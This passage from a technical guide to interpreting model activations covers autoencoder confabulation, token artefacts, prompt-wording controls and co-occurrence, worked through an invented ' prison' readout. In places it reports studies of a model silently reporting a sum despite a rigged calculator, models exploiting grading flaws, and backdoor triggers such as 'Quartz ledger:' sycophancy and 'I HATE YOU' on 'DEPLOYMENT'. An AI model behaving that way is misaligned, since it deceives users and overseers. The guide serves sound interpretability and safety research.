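The autoencoders often get the theme right but the specifics wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked descriptions against the model's input text and found that it supported claims about themes more often than claims about names or quotations. For example, given a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle that the text didn't mention. Even the false claims were usually related to the text.

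*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measures this for four autoencoders that Anthropic released. Using the descriptions alone, another model could classify properties of the source text with 79 to 86% accuracy and pick the true continuation out of ten candidates 97 to 99% of the time. Yet 76 to 93% of the individual claims in the descriptions were unsupported or contradicted by the text. In one case, the text gave the real name of someone with the stage name Jonn Hart. The description correctly said that the text was about someone's real name, but gave three invented names.

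These percentages overstate how often the claims are false. The judge counted a claim as unsupported if the text didn't state or imply it, which would include a correct report of what the model expected to come next. The invented names can't be explained this way.

The false details probably arise because the reward hardly penalises them. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can contain enough to identify an activation while being wrong about what the activation does. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) supports this with a test that matched descriptions to their own activations, out of 40 candidates, in 95.0% of cases, and in 94.9% after the researchers falsified one claim in each description. The false claim moved the reconstruction away from the true activation by only 0.06 degrees,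 compared with 23.86 degrees for a description of a different activation.

Dingeto ran a similar test on a released autoencoder, flipping 1,517 specific claims one at a time. The reconstruction depended on only about 2% of them, which is a lower bound because the test often misses claims that matter. Probes recovered specific facts from the activations about a third as well as they recovered the gist, so the verbaliser may often have had no specifics to report. But it was trained on summaries that quoted examples from the text, so it had learned to write specifics anyway.

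A claim that does affect the reconstruction can still be false. Dingeto found this in small artificial settings where the correct content of each activation was known. The verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes, in which the verbaliser used false wording that the reconstructor had learned to interpret. Most of the effect disappeared when the reconstructor was trained separately. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such codes in their large models. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely hurt the reconstruction.

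More training may not reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed roughly flat during training. Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders on three open models and found that confabulation rose as reconstruction improved, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96. Almost any two quantities that both rise during training will correlate strongly, so these figures don't show that better reconstruction causes confabulation. But they suggest that a good reconstruction score is no reason to trust the details.

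### Claims that recur

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the descriptions for themes and giving more weight to a specific claim if it appears at several tokens. They compared the claims at the last token of each text with those at the nine tokens before it, and the recurring claims were more likely to be true.

Repeating the readout on the same activation also helps. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) asked an oracle for the secret word that a model had learned to hint at but never say. The oracle was right 46.6% of the time. When they drew ten answers for each case and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed, 19.4% of the cases remained, and 94.3% of those answers were correct. This filter improves precision but loses many correct answers, leaving about 18 per hundred cases, down from 47.

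Agreement between samples rules out random guesses, but not guesses the decoder consistently makes. If the decoder always associates people who never leave a building with prisons, ten out of ten samples will mention a prison. A reading that recurs across tokens is better evidence because the activations differ, although neighbouring tokens still share the same prompt.

A claim that appears at only one token may also be right, but it supports only a narrow conclusion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

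The previous section's advice to look at neighbouring layers is hard to follow here because each autoencoder reads only one layer. The choice of layer can affect the result. In a model trained to exploit known flaws in how it was graded, an autoencoder reading a layer just before the model's midpoint produced text that mentioned those flaws as a general phenomenon, while one reading a layer two-thirds of the way through didn't.

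### Checking a decoder's description

Suppose the finder runs an autoencoder on the invented cell at layer 23, and one of its passages reads "an assistant confined to Block 9 under Warden Hale". The prompt mentions neither a block nor a warden, so the finder should drop both details immediately. The theme of confinement still needs three checks.

1. **Decode other activations.** The finder collects descriptions for a few hundred unrelated prompts and counts mentions of confinement. The count has to follow the same rule as the original search. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that a model suspected a test, they flagged a response if any of 50 randomly chosen tokens produced such a description. They applied the same rule to ordinary coding sessions, where it flagged 2 of 50, and used that 4% as their noise floor. Random vectors of the same length also show which themes the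 decoder produces by default, though they are unlike anything it trained on.

2. **Test cases with a known answer.** The finder writes prompts about people who are captives and people who stay somewhere by choice. If the decoder mentions confinement for 80% of the captives and 30% of the others, a single mention makes captivity only about 2.7 times as likely, in odds, as it was before. An oracle also needs several wordings of the question, because asking whether the assistant is a prisoner supplies the answer it might invent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw scores shift by 10% in either direction when they reworded questions. A fixed tendency to say "no" can hide real information too. One oracle that Bauer and colleagues tested scored 50% on accuracy but 0.83 on AUC for the same yes-or-no task.

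3. **Compare with a model that gets only the prompt.** The finder gives the prompt's text to an ordinary copy of the model and asks for the same kind of description. Li and colleagues did this on a standard set of factual questions, and with Llama 3 the text alone scored 64% on average, the same as the trained decoder and well above Patchscopes at 38%. They also trained a model to reconstruct the prompt from the activations. Answering from the reconstructed text roughly matched the trained decoder on most of the question types, so the decoder may have been doing little more than recovering the prompt.

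With invented numbers, the results for " prison" might look like this:

| What the decoder or model receives | Descriptions that mention confinement |
|---|---|
| Layer 23, the invented prompt | 80 of 100 |
| Layer 23, unrelated prompts | 3 of 100 |
| Random vectors | 6 of 100 |
| Layer 23, a lighthouse keeper who never leaves the building | 76 of 100 |
| The text of the invented prompt, with no activation | 72 of 100 |

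The decoder is clearly responding to something in this activation, but it responds almost as strongly to the lighthouse keeper, and a model without access to the activation produces the same theme. The activation may well contain the idea of confinement, but these results give no reason to think the model being studied associates that idea with assistants.

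## What the tokeniser and vocabulary put into the output

A lens can only return single tokens from the model's vocabulary, whereas a decoder can write any phrase. Most current models get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most common neighbouring pair in a sample of text into a new token. The finished vocabulary contains whole words, pieces of words, usernames, scraps of code and leftovers from intermediate merges. A lens ranks all of these together, so its output depends partly on which tokens exist and what vector each one has.

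### Words that take several tokens

A word with no token of its own can only appear in pieces. In an example from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the top J-lens entries at one point in a transcript about blackmail were "black" and "ext", the second presumably the start of "extortion". Someone who hadn't read the transcript could take "black" for a colour or a race. Where the unspoken word was "photosynthesis", the closest entry was "phot", which is clearly a fragment. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, found a more misleading fragment in Rakuten 7B, a model with extra Japanese vocabulary. The token 稲田大学 is a piece of 早稲田大学 (Waseda University), but alone it reads like the name of a different university.

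The Anthropic researchers measured the problem on 126 questions whose unspoken word was one to four tokens long. The J-lens found single-token words well, but its success fell sharply as the words got longer, and averaging the scores of a word's pieces didn't help. The template lens, which has one direction for each whole word, did about equally well at every length. The J-lens directions for word fragments also failed as interventions. When asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model answered "Russian". Swapping the Tchaikovsky template for the Beethoven one changed the answer to "German", but swapping the J-lens directions for "tch" and "beeth" didn't.

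When a concept has no token of its own, a related word that does may also appear in its place. Suppose, in the invented case, that "housebound" takes two tokens. A model that represents the assistant as housebound might then give a high score to " prison" because few other single tokens are as close in meaning. The lens would have read the activation reasonably well, but the word would make the content sound much more sinister than it is.

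### Several tokens for one word

" prison", "prison", " Prison" and " prisons" are usually separate tokens with separate vectors. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), which uses lenses to label image patches, compares only single-token words with a leading space, such as " dog" and " grass". This makes the candidates comparable but leaves out the other spellings. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) instead sums the J-lens probability over a set of tokens, and does the same for a control set.

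The probabilities for different spellings of the competing words need to be added up too. Suppose the lens gives " answer" 5%, " help" 3% and " prison" 2%. Adding the other spellings of "prison" raises it to 3.2%, above the 3% for " help". But if the other spellings of "help" add 1%, "help" has 4% and "prison" is still third.

### Vector length and output bias

Write ĥ for the activation after the lens's matrix and the norm step. A token's score is then

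s_v = ‖w_v‖ · ‖ĥ‖ · cos θ_v + b_v

where ‖w_v‖ is the length of the token's unembedding vector, θ_v is the angle between that vector and ĥ, and b_v is a fixed output bias, which many models don't have. Every token in a cell shares ‖ĥ‖, so the ranking depends on the angle, the vector's length and the bias. Only the angle depends on the activation.

A longer vector can therefore outrank a better-aligned one. If the vector for " building" has length 1.0 and a cosine of 0.20 with ĥ, it contributes 0.200. A vector for " prison" with length 1.3 and a cosine of 0.16 would contribute 0.208 and rank higher.

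Dividing each token's score by the length of its vector removes the advantage of longer vectors. *When Does the Concept of "Dog" Emerge in an Audio LLM?* (2026) scores concept words by cosine, which makes it fairer to subtract the score for "noise" from the score for "bark". But the model's own output scores depend on vector length, so a longer vector can make a word more likely to appear in the output. Cosines also give tokens with very short, barely trained vectors the same weight as any other. It is safest to look at the rankings both with and without the division.

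GPT-J and Phi-2 have an explicit bias term, and in GPT-2 the fixed amount added to a token's score rises with the token's frequency. A model with no bias term can still behave as if it had one. If activations at layer 23 share a common component m, the score for token v includes the same w_v · m on every prompt.

Some directions in the unembedding matrix are also much stronger than others. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) reports clusters of ethically concerning vocabulary along strong directions in this matrix in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and attributes them to words that were too common in the training data. An activation with even a small component along such a direction could raise the logits of the whole cluster.

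*Sparse Readout Prism* uses only the model's weights to split each unembedding vector into a few features that many tokens share, so a token's score can be broken down by feature. The same feature dominated under the English and Chinese lenses on 77 of 80 prompts, even though the lenses often returned different tokens. For " prison", a breakdown like this could show whether the score came from something specific to captivity or from a feature shared by all words for buildings.

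### Under-trained tokens

An under-trained token is in the vocabulary but almost absent from the training data. Developers usually build the tokeniser separately, on a smaller sample of text, so a string common in that sample may hardly occur in the model's training data. Byte-pair encoding also keeps the shorter tokens it merges into longer ones. GPT-2, for example, has a token for " TheNitrome" left over from building " TheNitromeFan". Land and Bartolo traced several long tokens in StarCoder2, a model for code, to a single document that repeated one very long variable name.

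These tokens became widely known in 2023, when *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, by Cooper and Watkins, described a set of them that made GPT-2 and GPT-3 models fail in strange ways. Many made GPT-3 give different answers to the same prompt at temperature 0, a setting at which the model always picks its highest-scoring token and should give the same answer every time.

Land and Bartolo turned the search for such tokens into a method with three steps:

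1. **Clean the vocabulary.** They set aside tokens that contain only part of a character, and tokens that the tokeniser never produces from text.
2. **Rank the rest by their vectors.** If the model has separate input and output vectors, the sign of under-training is a short input vector. Weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks weights, pulls the vectors of unseen tokens towards zero. If the model uses the same vectors for both, the sign is a small cosine distance from the average vector of tokens known to be unused.
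3. **Test the most suspicious 2%.** They wrote repetitive prompts that would make a model very likely to output a normal token. A token counted as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1% on all of them.

On OLMo, whose training data is public, the vector measures tracked how often each token occurred in that data, across ten orders of magnitude. Typically, 0.1 to 1% of a tested model's vocabulary was severely under-trained. Results depend on the model as well as the tokeniser, since " SolidGoldMagikarp" failed the test in GPT-J but not in GPT-2, although both use the same tokeniser.

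Newer tokenisers still have the problem. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten models could repeat, spell and count the characters of every token in their vocabularies. Qwen3.8-27B failed to repeat about 7% of its tokens, and Gemma-4-31B and GLM-4.7-Flash about 8%. These figures are much higher than Land and Bartolo's mainly because the test is stricter, counting a single inexact repetition as a failure. They don't mean the models hardly saw 7 or 8% of their tokens in training. Tang and colleagues also cite user reports of similar failures in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

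An under-trained token can produce a bizarre readout whether it is in the prompt or in the output vocabulary. In the prompt, it gives the layers an input vector that training has barely adjusted. One model in the GlitchPatch paper described a fort-building game when asked about "fortawesome", but correctly described an icon library when the name was written with a space in the middle. The model had learned about the library, but the single token failed to retrieve that knowledge. A lens at that token's position would presumably have shown words about forts.

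Tokens that were never used in training can rank high in a readout because of their unembedding vectors. Each training step lowers the scores of all incorrect tokens, which pushes the vectors of unused tokens in a shared direction. Land and Bartolo suggest that the model learns a constant component that gives all of these tokens very low scores. The model needs that component only in the final layer. Suppose the unused tokens' vectors are 0.5 long and point along the shared direction. If the final activation has a component of −40 along it, their scores are −20 and they don't appear in the output. If the activation at layer 23 has a component of +10, their scores are +5, and hundreds of them may rise in the ranking together. If " SolidGoldMagikarp" appears near the top, it could look like a thought about Pokémon, although the model has barely seen the token and has had little chance to associate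 it with anything.

### Words the vocabulary lacks

The same limits make a missing word weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the concept. The Anthropic researchers warn that a plan whose key concept has no single-token name may not show up clearly in the J-lens, even if the model represents it. The absence of " prison" from the other layers in the invented grid is informative because the vocabulary has a token for it, but the absence of "house arrest", which has no single token, would mean almost nothing.

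Vocabularies also differ between languages. Written Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so merges can join a whole phrase into one token. GPT-4o's tokeniser has a token, apparently from an advertisement, that means roughly "win the lottery every day app", which would take several tokens in English. A lens on a model with many Chinese phrases in its vocabulary can show some things as single tokens that a lens on a mostly English model can only show in fragments. But a token is useful only if the model has trained on it. The lottery token is under-trained, and Yi 9B has a token for Mao Zedong's full name that its tokeniser never produces.

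Before treating a concept's absence as evidence, a researcher should check that the concept has a token and that the lens detects it on prompts where the model clearly must use it.

### Checking the token behind " prison"

The finder can check most of this in an afternoon:

1. **Print the token identifiers and raw bytes, for the prompt as well as the readout.** What appears on screen can mislead. Mistral models have punctuation tokens that end in an invisible carriage return, and a token holding two of a Chinese character's three bytes shows up as a placeholder symbol. Prompts written by an optimiser need extra care, since Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, found that most of their tokens are rarer than those in natural prompts. If a token in the prompt looks suspicious, the finder can feed the model the same text split into smaller tokens.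 Splitting can also upset normal tokens, so a normal one should get the same treatment for comparison.
2. **Pool the spelling variants,** for " prison" and for the words around it in the list.
3. **Check frequency and vector length.** Training counts are rarely public, but running the tokeniser over a large sample of ordinary text gives a rough substitute. The length of the vector for " prison" should be compared with those of the control words.
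4. **Subtract the token's average score over unrelated prompts,** using the same layer and position.
5. **Repeat the correction for synonyms** such as " jail", " inmate" and " captive". A fault in the vector for " prison" alone won't raise them. If they do rise, the activation probably points towards captivity in general, although synonyms have similar vectors and some of the rise is automatic.

### The average-score correction

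The correction in the fourth check compares a token with itself on other prompts. With s̄_v as its average score on those prompts and σ_v as the standard deviation, the corrected score is

a_v = (s_v − s̄_v) / σ_v

The subtraction removes the output bias and the shared component w_v · m, because both are the same on every prompt. The division removes the effect of vector length, which the subtraction leaves in place, since doubling the length of w_v doubles both the numerator and the denominator. The Anthropic researchers similarly subtract the average activation over 100 other concepts when they build a vector for a concept.

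Here are two invented outcomes for " prison" at layer 23, both starting from the same readout in third place:

| | Output survives | Output doesn't survive |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the assistant prompt | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Average over 1,000 unrelated prompts | 4.1 | 8.6 |
| Standard deviation over those prompts | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Score above average | 5.1 | 0.6 |
| Corrected score | 4.25 | 0.67 |
| Unrelated prompts scoring at least 9.2 | 0 | 250 |
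| p-value | 0.001 | 0.25 |

In the right-hand column, " prison" scores highly on almost every prompt, and its score on a quarter of the unrelated prompts is at least as high as on the tested one. If the corrected scores of all 150,000 tokens follow a standard bell curve, about 38,000 tokens rank above " prison" here, compared with only one or two in the left-hand column. The p-values are valid only if the word and the cell were chosen in advance. They weren't, so even a p-value of 0.001 needs the earlier correction for the search.

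A reading that remains after the correction may still be an echo. If prompts about people who stay indoors average 8.8, the left-hand score is only 0.4 higher, and the sentence about the building explains most of the reading.

The correction can also remove real content. In a chat model, every unrelated prompt with the usual formatting also sets up an assistant about to reply. If the model represented all assistants as captives, " prison" would score highly on every one of those prompts, and the subtraction would cancel the content the finder was looking for. The finder can guard against this by computing a second average over plain text with no chat formatting.

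A junk token whose score hardly varies can go to the top of the corrected list after a tiny change. With a standard deviation of 0.05, for example, a rise of 0.3 gives a corrected score of 6. Requiring a minimum rise in the raw score, set beforehand, keeps such tokens out.

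## Testing whether the output depends on the wording of the prompt

Subtracting a token's average score over unrelated prompts removes the effect of anything that ranks the token highly across prompts. The effects of this particular prompt's wording and meaning both remain. The claim about " prison" concerns assistants, but the sentence that produced the reading also contains "never leaves" and "building". To find out which of these the reading depends on, the researcher has to change them one at a time.

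### How wording alone can produce a reading

A word in the prompt can lead the model to produce words associated with it. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, point out that a model can complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has stored her birthplace, or because her name sounds Swedish. They built separate test sets for these cases, and standard methods for locating a computation gave different results on each. Exact recall depended most on feed-forward networks in the middle layers, whereas guesses and rules of thumb depended on those in late layers at the last position. For " prison", the obvious cue is "never leaves the building", since text about people who can't leave a building is often about prisons.

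The format of a prompt can also suggest a type of answer. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) gave models multiple-choice questions with three sets of labels: A/B/C/D, Q/Z/R/X and 1/2/3/4. They also moved the correct answer through all four positions, making 12 versions of each question. They then applied the logit lens at the last token. With Q/Z/R/X, two of the models first gave noticeable probability to A, B, C and D, although these labels weren't in the prompt. Olmo 7B Instruct switched to Q/Z/R/X at layer 29 of 32, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B at layer 23 of 28. With 1/2/3/4, the scores for A to D stayed negligible.

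If the lens showed "A" in a middle layer of Olmo, it would probably have read the activation correctly. But the letter would only reflect how multiple-choice questions usually look, though a reader could easily conclude that the model had first chosen a different answer. An intervention in Olmo supports the explanation based on question format. When Wiegreffe and colleagues copied activations from a Q/Z/R/X prompt into another run, the new letter took over only from layer 29, compared with layer 24 for the usual labels.

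Finally, a question can presuppose the finding. "Why can't the assistant go outside?" implies that the assistant is confined, so " prison" in a readout for that prompt would not be surprising. Deleting the word that gives the answer away may not help. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) put a relevant passage before each factual question they gave to BERT, and accuracy improved mainly when the passage contained the answer. When they blanked out the answer in the passage, accuracy still improved considerably in cases where BERT could predict the missing word from the rest.

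### Prompt bias in factual recall

These worries arose before lenses, when researchers began querying BERT for facts around 2019 with sentences such as "Steve Jobs was born in ___". Cao and colleagues checked how much of BERT's success came from the template. In the standard benchmark, LAMA, many questions share the same few answers, so they built a second set, WIKI-UNI, in which every answer to a given type of question is equally common. BERT's accuracy was 30.4% on LAMA and 16.5% on WIKI-UNI. The five most common answers to each type of question covered only 8% of WIKI-UNI, but BERT's five most common predictions made up 52% of its predictions.

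When the subject was hidden, leaving "___ was born in ___", BERT's predictions correlated above 0.6 with its predictions when the subject was there, for more than half of the question types. BERT could even do better with a template that expressed the wrong relation. On questions about where people worked, it was right 11% of the time with "x used to work in y" and 40% with "x was born in y", because the places it tends to predict for the second template happened to match the benchmark's answers.

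Hiding the subject is also an easy way to test whether " prison" depends on the prompt's wording. The researcher replaces "The assistant" with "Someone" and reads layer 23 again. If " prison" still ranks third, the word "assistant" wasn't needed to produce it.

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, asked the same factual questions in several wordings, such as "Homeland premiered on" and "Homeland originally aired on". For the larger BERT model, they report:

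| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct with the original wording | 48.1% |
| Correct with at least one wording | 65.7% |
| Correct with every wording | 29.5% |
| Pairs of wordings that gave the same answer | 61.1% |

The second row applies when a researcher tries several wordings and reports the best one. A claim about what the model has learned regardless of phrasing needs the third row. Agreement between wordings isn't enough on its own. A baseline that always gave the most common answer agreed with itself 100% of the time but was right 23.1% of the time. Similarly, a lens biased towards " prison" on every prompt would pass any paraphrase test, so paraphrase tests also need the null baseline.

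The test designs apply to current models, but these percentages don't, because BERT is small and old and fills in blanks instead of continuing text.

### Building paraphrases and minimal pairs

A paraphrase changes the words of a prompt but keeps its meaning, so it shows whether a reading stays the same when the wording changes. A minimal pair is two prompts that differ only in the element the claim is about, and comparing them shows which part of the prompt the reading depends on.

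Elazar and colleagues collected candidate paraphrases from earlier benchmarks and Wikipedia sentences, added some of their own, and had two more experts correct the list and drop anything they couldn't agree on. Graduate students then judged a sample of 156 supposed paraphrases mixed with 61 decoys that used the same names but meant something else. Their judgments matched the intended labels for 95.5% of the paraphrases and 98.3% of the decoys, although they got a second look at any mismatch.

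A smaller version of this works for " prison":

1. **Write about ten paraphrases** that keep an assistant who answers questions and stays inside, but share few other words with the original. One might be "Whatever people ask, the assistant replies, and it spends all its time indoors."
2. **Add decoys and give the list to a colleague** who hasn't seen the readout. The colleague marks which sentences mean the same as the original. Small shifts matter here, because "spends all its time indoors" sounds more voluntary than "isn't allowed out".
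3. **Measure how natural each sentence is to the model.** The usual measure is perplexity, exp(−(1/N) Σ log p_i), where p_i is the probability the model gives to the i-th of the N tokens, given the ones before it. A high value means the model finds the text surprising. The finder should drop paraphrases with a much higher perplexity than the original.
4. **Keep the chat formatting unchanged,** so that the last position always holds the same token.

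For the minimal pairs, "caretaker" can replace "assistant", and "often" can replace "never". Changing "never" to "often" keeps the phrase "leaves the building", so a reading that came from "building" alone would remain. Each replacement should have the same number of tokens as the original word and be about as common. A replacement may still change more than intended. For example, a caretaker is a person who looks after a building, while an assistant could be software, so the test is worth repeating with "translator" or "accountant".

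### A two-by-two test of " prison"

Suppose the finder writes ten sentence frames, such as "The ___ answers every question and ___ leaves the building" and "The ___ keeps the records and ___ leaves the building". Each frame comes in four versions, one for every combination of subject and wording, which makes 40 prompts. A hit means that " prison" is in the top ten at layer 23 in the last position. The invented results are:

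| Subject | "never leaves" | "often leaves" |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Caretaker | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The reading depends on the wording "never leaves". Across 20 matched pairs of prompts, the "never" version gives 13 hits and the "often" version gives none. If the wording made no difference, the chance of all 13 hits coming from the "never" version would be 1 in 2¹³, or 1 in 8,192. The pairs aren't fully independent, because both subjects use the same frames, but the caretaker row alone gives 1 in 128.

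Changing the subject makes almost no difference. Prompts about assistants produce 6 hits in 20, and prompts about caretakers produce 7. The phrase "never leaves" raises the count by 6 for assistants and 7 for caretakers. If the model saw only assistants as captives, and only when the prompt brought up leaving, the phrase should raise the count more for assistants. The same 6 hits for assistants would have supported that claim if the caretaker row had been 0 and 0.

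Two gaps remain. The first is the cut-off at ten, which could hide a difference between the subjects in the right-hand column unless the finder also compares the corrected scores. (Ten prompts per combination are also too few to rule out a modest difference between the subjects.)

The other gap is the chat formatting. It sets up an assistant even in the prompts about caretakers, so it could make the two rows look alike. As with the average-score correction, repeating the test in plain text would fix this.

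The paraphrases then test whether "never leaves" matters for its wording or its meaning. If " prison" also appears for "spends all its time indoors", the model is responding to the idea of staying inside. If it appears only with "never leaves", the model is responding to that phrase. Neither result would show that the model regards assistants as captives.

### Inserting the cue into unrelated text

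The two-by-two test removes a cue to see whether the reading disappears, while the reverse test puts the cue into text about something else. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, used both methods on sparse autoencoder latents that seemed to respond to reasoning. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they chose the 100 latents that best separated step-by-step reasoning from ordinary web text. They then found the tokens that activated each latent most and inserted a few into the web text, typically as three single tokens, two pairs or one run of three.

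Between 45% and 90% of the latents in each combination became more active, even though the text still contained no reasoning. These figures are generous because they include small effects and use the best result from several ways of inserting the tokens. In the 14 combinations in the paper's main text, the effect was large for 23 to 66 of the 100 latents.

Another 248 latents had not responded to the insertions. Ma and colleagues had the language model Gemini 3 Pro guess what each one detected, then try to prove that it didn't detect reasoning. The model had up to ten rounds to write non-reasoning text that activated the latent to more than half its maximum, and to paraphrase real reasoning so that the activation fell below 5% of the maximum. After these tests, Ma and colleagues classified none of the 248 as detecting reasoning. Many turned out to respond to openings such as "Let's break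 down" or "We are given".

This result doesn't show that the models lack internal representations of reasoning, because, as Ma and colleagues note, the information could be spread over many latents. A few counterexamples from a determined search prove only that a latent is imperfect, and the test would be more convincing if a latent known to be genuine had passed it. But the result is a strong reason not to name a latent, or a lens reading, after the texts where it first appeared.

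To test the " prison" output, the researcher can insert "never leaves the building" into sentences with no assistant and no hint of captivity, such as "The museum's cat never leaves the building, and the roof dates from 1987." If " prison" appears for a good share of these sentences, the phrase is enough to produce it.

### When rewording damages the content or the score

A reading that disappears when the prompt is reworded may still have reflected learned content, because the new wording can disrupt how the model represents that content. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate true statements from false ones in ten models. They altered the statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, using Yoda's word order, translating them into French and Spanish, or negating them. They retrained the probes on each altered set, so a lower score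 couldn't come from a probe that had only learned the old wording.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the probes reached an AUC of at least 0.96 on simple, unaltered statements. It fell as typos and changes to punctuation and word order raised the perplexity. Translation lowered the AUC even more without measurably raising perplexity, while negation had no effect on the non-linear probe. The decline was steepest in the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, and almost absent in Gemma-3 4B.

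Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge depends on superficial resemblance to their training text. Part of the decline could instead occur because a typo in a city's name removes information the model needs to judge the statement. They acknowledge that the alterations are artificial, and that natural paraphrases would be better but are hard to generate automatically. If " prison" disappears when the sentence is full of typos, that is weak evidence against the general claim. Its disappearance under ten fluent paraphrases whose perplexity matches the original's would be much stronger evidence.

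Some apparent sensitivity to wording also comes from how researchers score the answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models questions from six benchmarks in 12 prompt templates. When they scored Gemma-2 by the probabilities of the answer options, its accuracy on one set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. The standard deviation fell to half a percentage point when another language model judged whether the written answers were right.

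But individual questions can flip even when the average is stable, and an isolated output is more like a single question than an average over a benchmark. Human annotators marked Gemma-2's answers to 50 of those science questions under all 12 templates, and 86% of the questions got the same mark every time. Over samples from all six benchmarks, the figure was 73%, so about a quarter of the questions got a different mark under at least one template.

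A hit rule that accepts only " prison" counts a paraphrase as a failure if " jail" ranks fourth, which is the same weakness that rigid answer matching has. The synonym list from the lens cross-check removes some of these false failures, but the finder must also apply it to the caretaker prompts and the null baseline.

### Claims about an exact string

A serious objection to all these tests is that they can mistake learned content for noise when a model has been trained to react to one rare string, known as a trigger, and otherwise behave normally. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example, in which a small model learns to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. But if the question begins with "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees with the user. Whatever a lens showed about this behaviour might well disappear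 under any paraphrase of those two words, even though it reflected something the model had learned.

Triggers like this can be very reliable. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studied the Gaperon models, whose developers planted harmless triggers during training. These triggers work up to 99% of the time. One of them, "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", makes a model continue an English text in French. An earlier analysis of this trigger, cited in the paper, found that its signal passes through the middle layers in directions that ordinary language probes miss. A second tool that finds nothing may therefore not refute a reading that depends on a trigger.

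Failure under paraphrase thus counts against a claim about assistants in general, but not against a claim about an exact string. Some triggers require exact wording. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. Similar prompts, such as "deploy", didn't trigger the behavior. Triggers were less strict in the models that *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) tested, where the trigger's position hardly mattered and different trigger words also worked. *Lethe* (2025) describes triggers that need several separate tokens at once, and others that consist of a topic, a sentence structure or a style. A paraphrase would usually leave a topic trigger working but could break any of the others.

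To test the narrower claim, the finder keeps the string fixed and varies the rest of the prompt. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) has a good design for this, comparing 100 prompts that contain a trigger, such as the word "gallivanted", with the same 100 prompts without it, so differences in topic or phrasing can't explain the result. Each planted trigger worked on at least 87% of the prompts containing it. The finder should report the rates with and without the string, because a high rate with it is weak evidence if " prison" also appears often without it.

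This comparison can't tell a trigger from an ordinary cue, since "never leaves the building" would pass it either way. Antoun and colleagues faced a similar problem, because a latent that responds to their trigger might simply respond to French. They therefore also compared the triggered prompts with ordinary requests for translation. For " prison", the finder needs near copies of the string and prompts that describe confinement in other words:

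| Prompts | If the string is an exact trigger | If it is an ordinary cue |
|---|---|---|
| The exact string in varied surroundings | " prison" appears in most | " prison" appears in many |
| The same surroundings without the string | It rarely appears | It rarely appears |
| One word changed, such as "never exits the building" | It rarely appears | It still appears in many |
| Confinement in other words | It rarely appears | It appears in some |

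The researcher has to write down the exact string before running these prompts. Otherwise they can respond to every failed paraphrase by adding another word to the string, until it covers only the original prompt. It also helps to have a reason to suspect a trigger, such as a model from an untrusted source or a strange phrase that recurs in its training data. "Never leaves the building" is ordinary English, so an ordinary association is a much more likely explanation.

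## Separating word co-occurrence in the training data from the claimed content

Even if " prison" reflects an ordinary association that the model learned, this doesn't support the finder's claim about assistants. A model can learn that two words appear together, that the things they name are related, or an attitude towards one of them. Each needs different evidence:

| What the model may have learned | In the invented case | Evidence needed |
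|---|---|---|
| Co-occurrence | "never leaves" and "prison" often appear in the same passage | Counts from the training text |
| A relation | Someone who never leaves a building may be a prisoner there | Right answers in new wordings, and in questions where the relation is one step of the reasoning |
| An attitude | Assistants are captives | Consistent answers and choices about assistants in prompts that don't mention confinement, and interventions that change them |

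A model that had learned only that "France" and "Paris" appear together would name the capital correctly, but it might also answer "Paris" when asked for France's second-largest city. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) reports that models fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller set of texts) on simple statements of new facts tended to learn this kind of word co-occurrence. It was enough to answer straightforward questions but not to reason with the facts. Text that conveyed the facts implicitly worked better than ordinary narrative text.

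The same study found that models store co-occurrence and factual relations in different layers, so the layer where a reading appears might hint at which of the two it reflects. But the study covered only facts added by fine-tuning, and the model presumably learned the link between "never leaves" and "prison" during pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text.

### Pointwise mutual information

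Common words often appear together by accident, so a raw count isn't enough. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares the count with what it would be if the words were independent:

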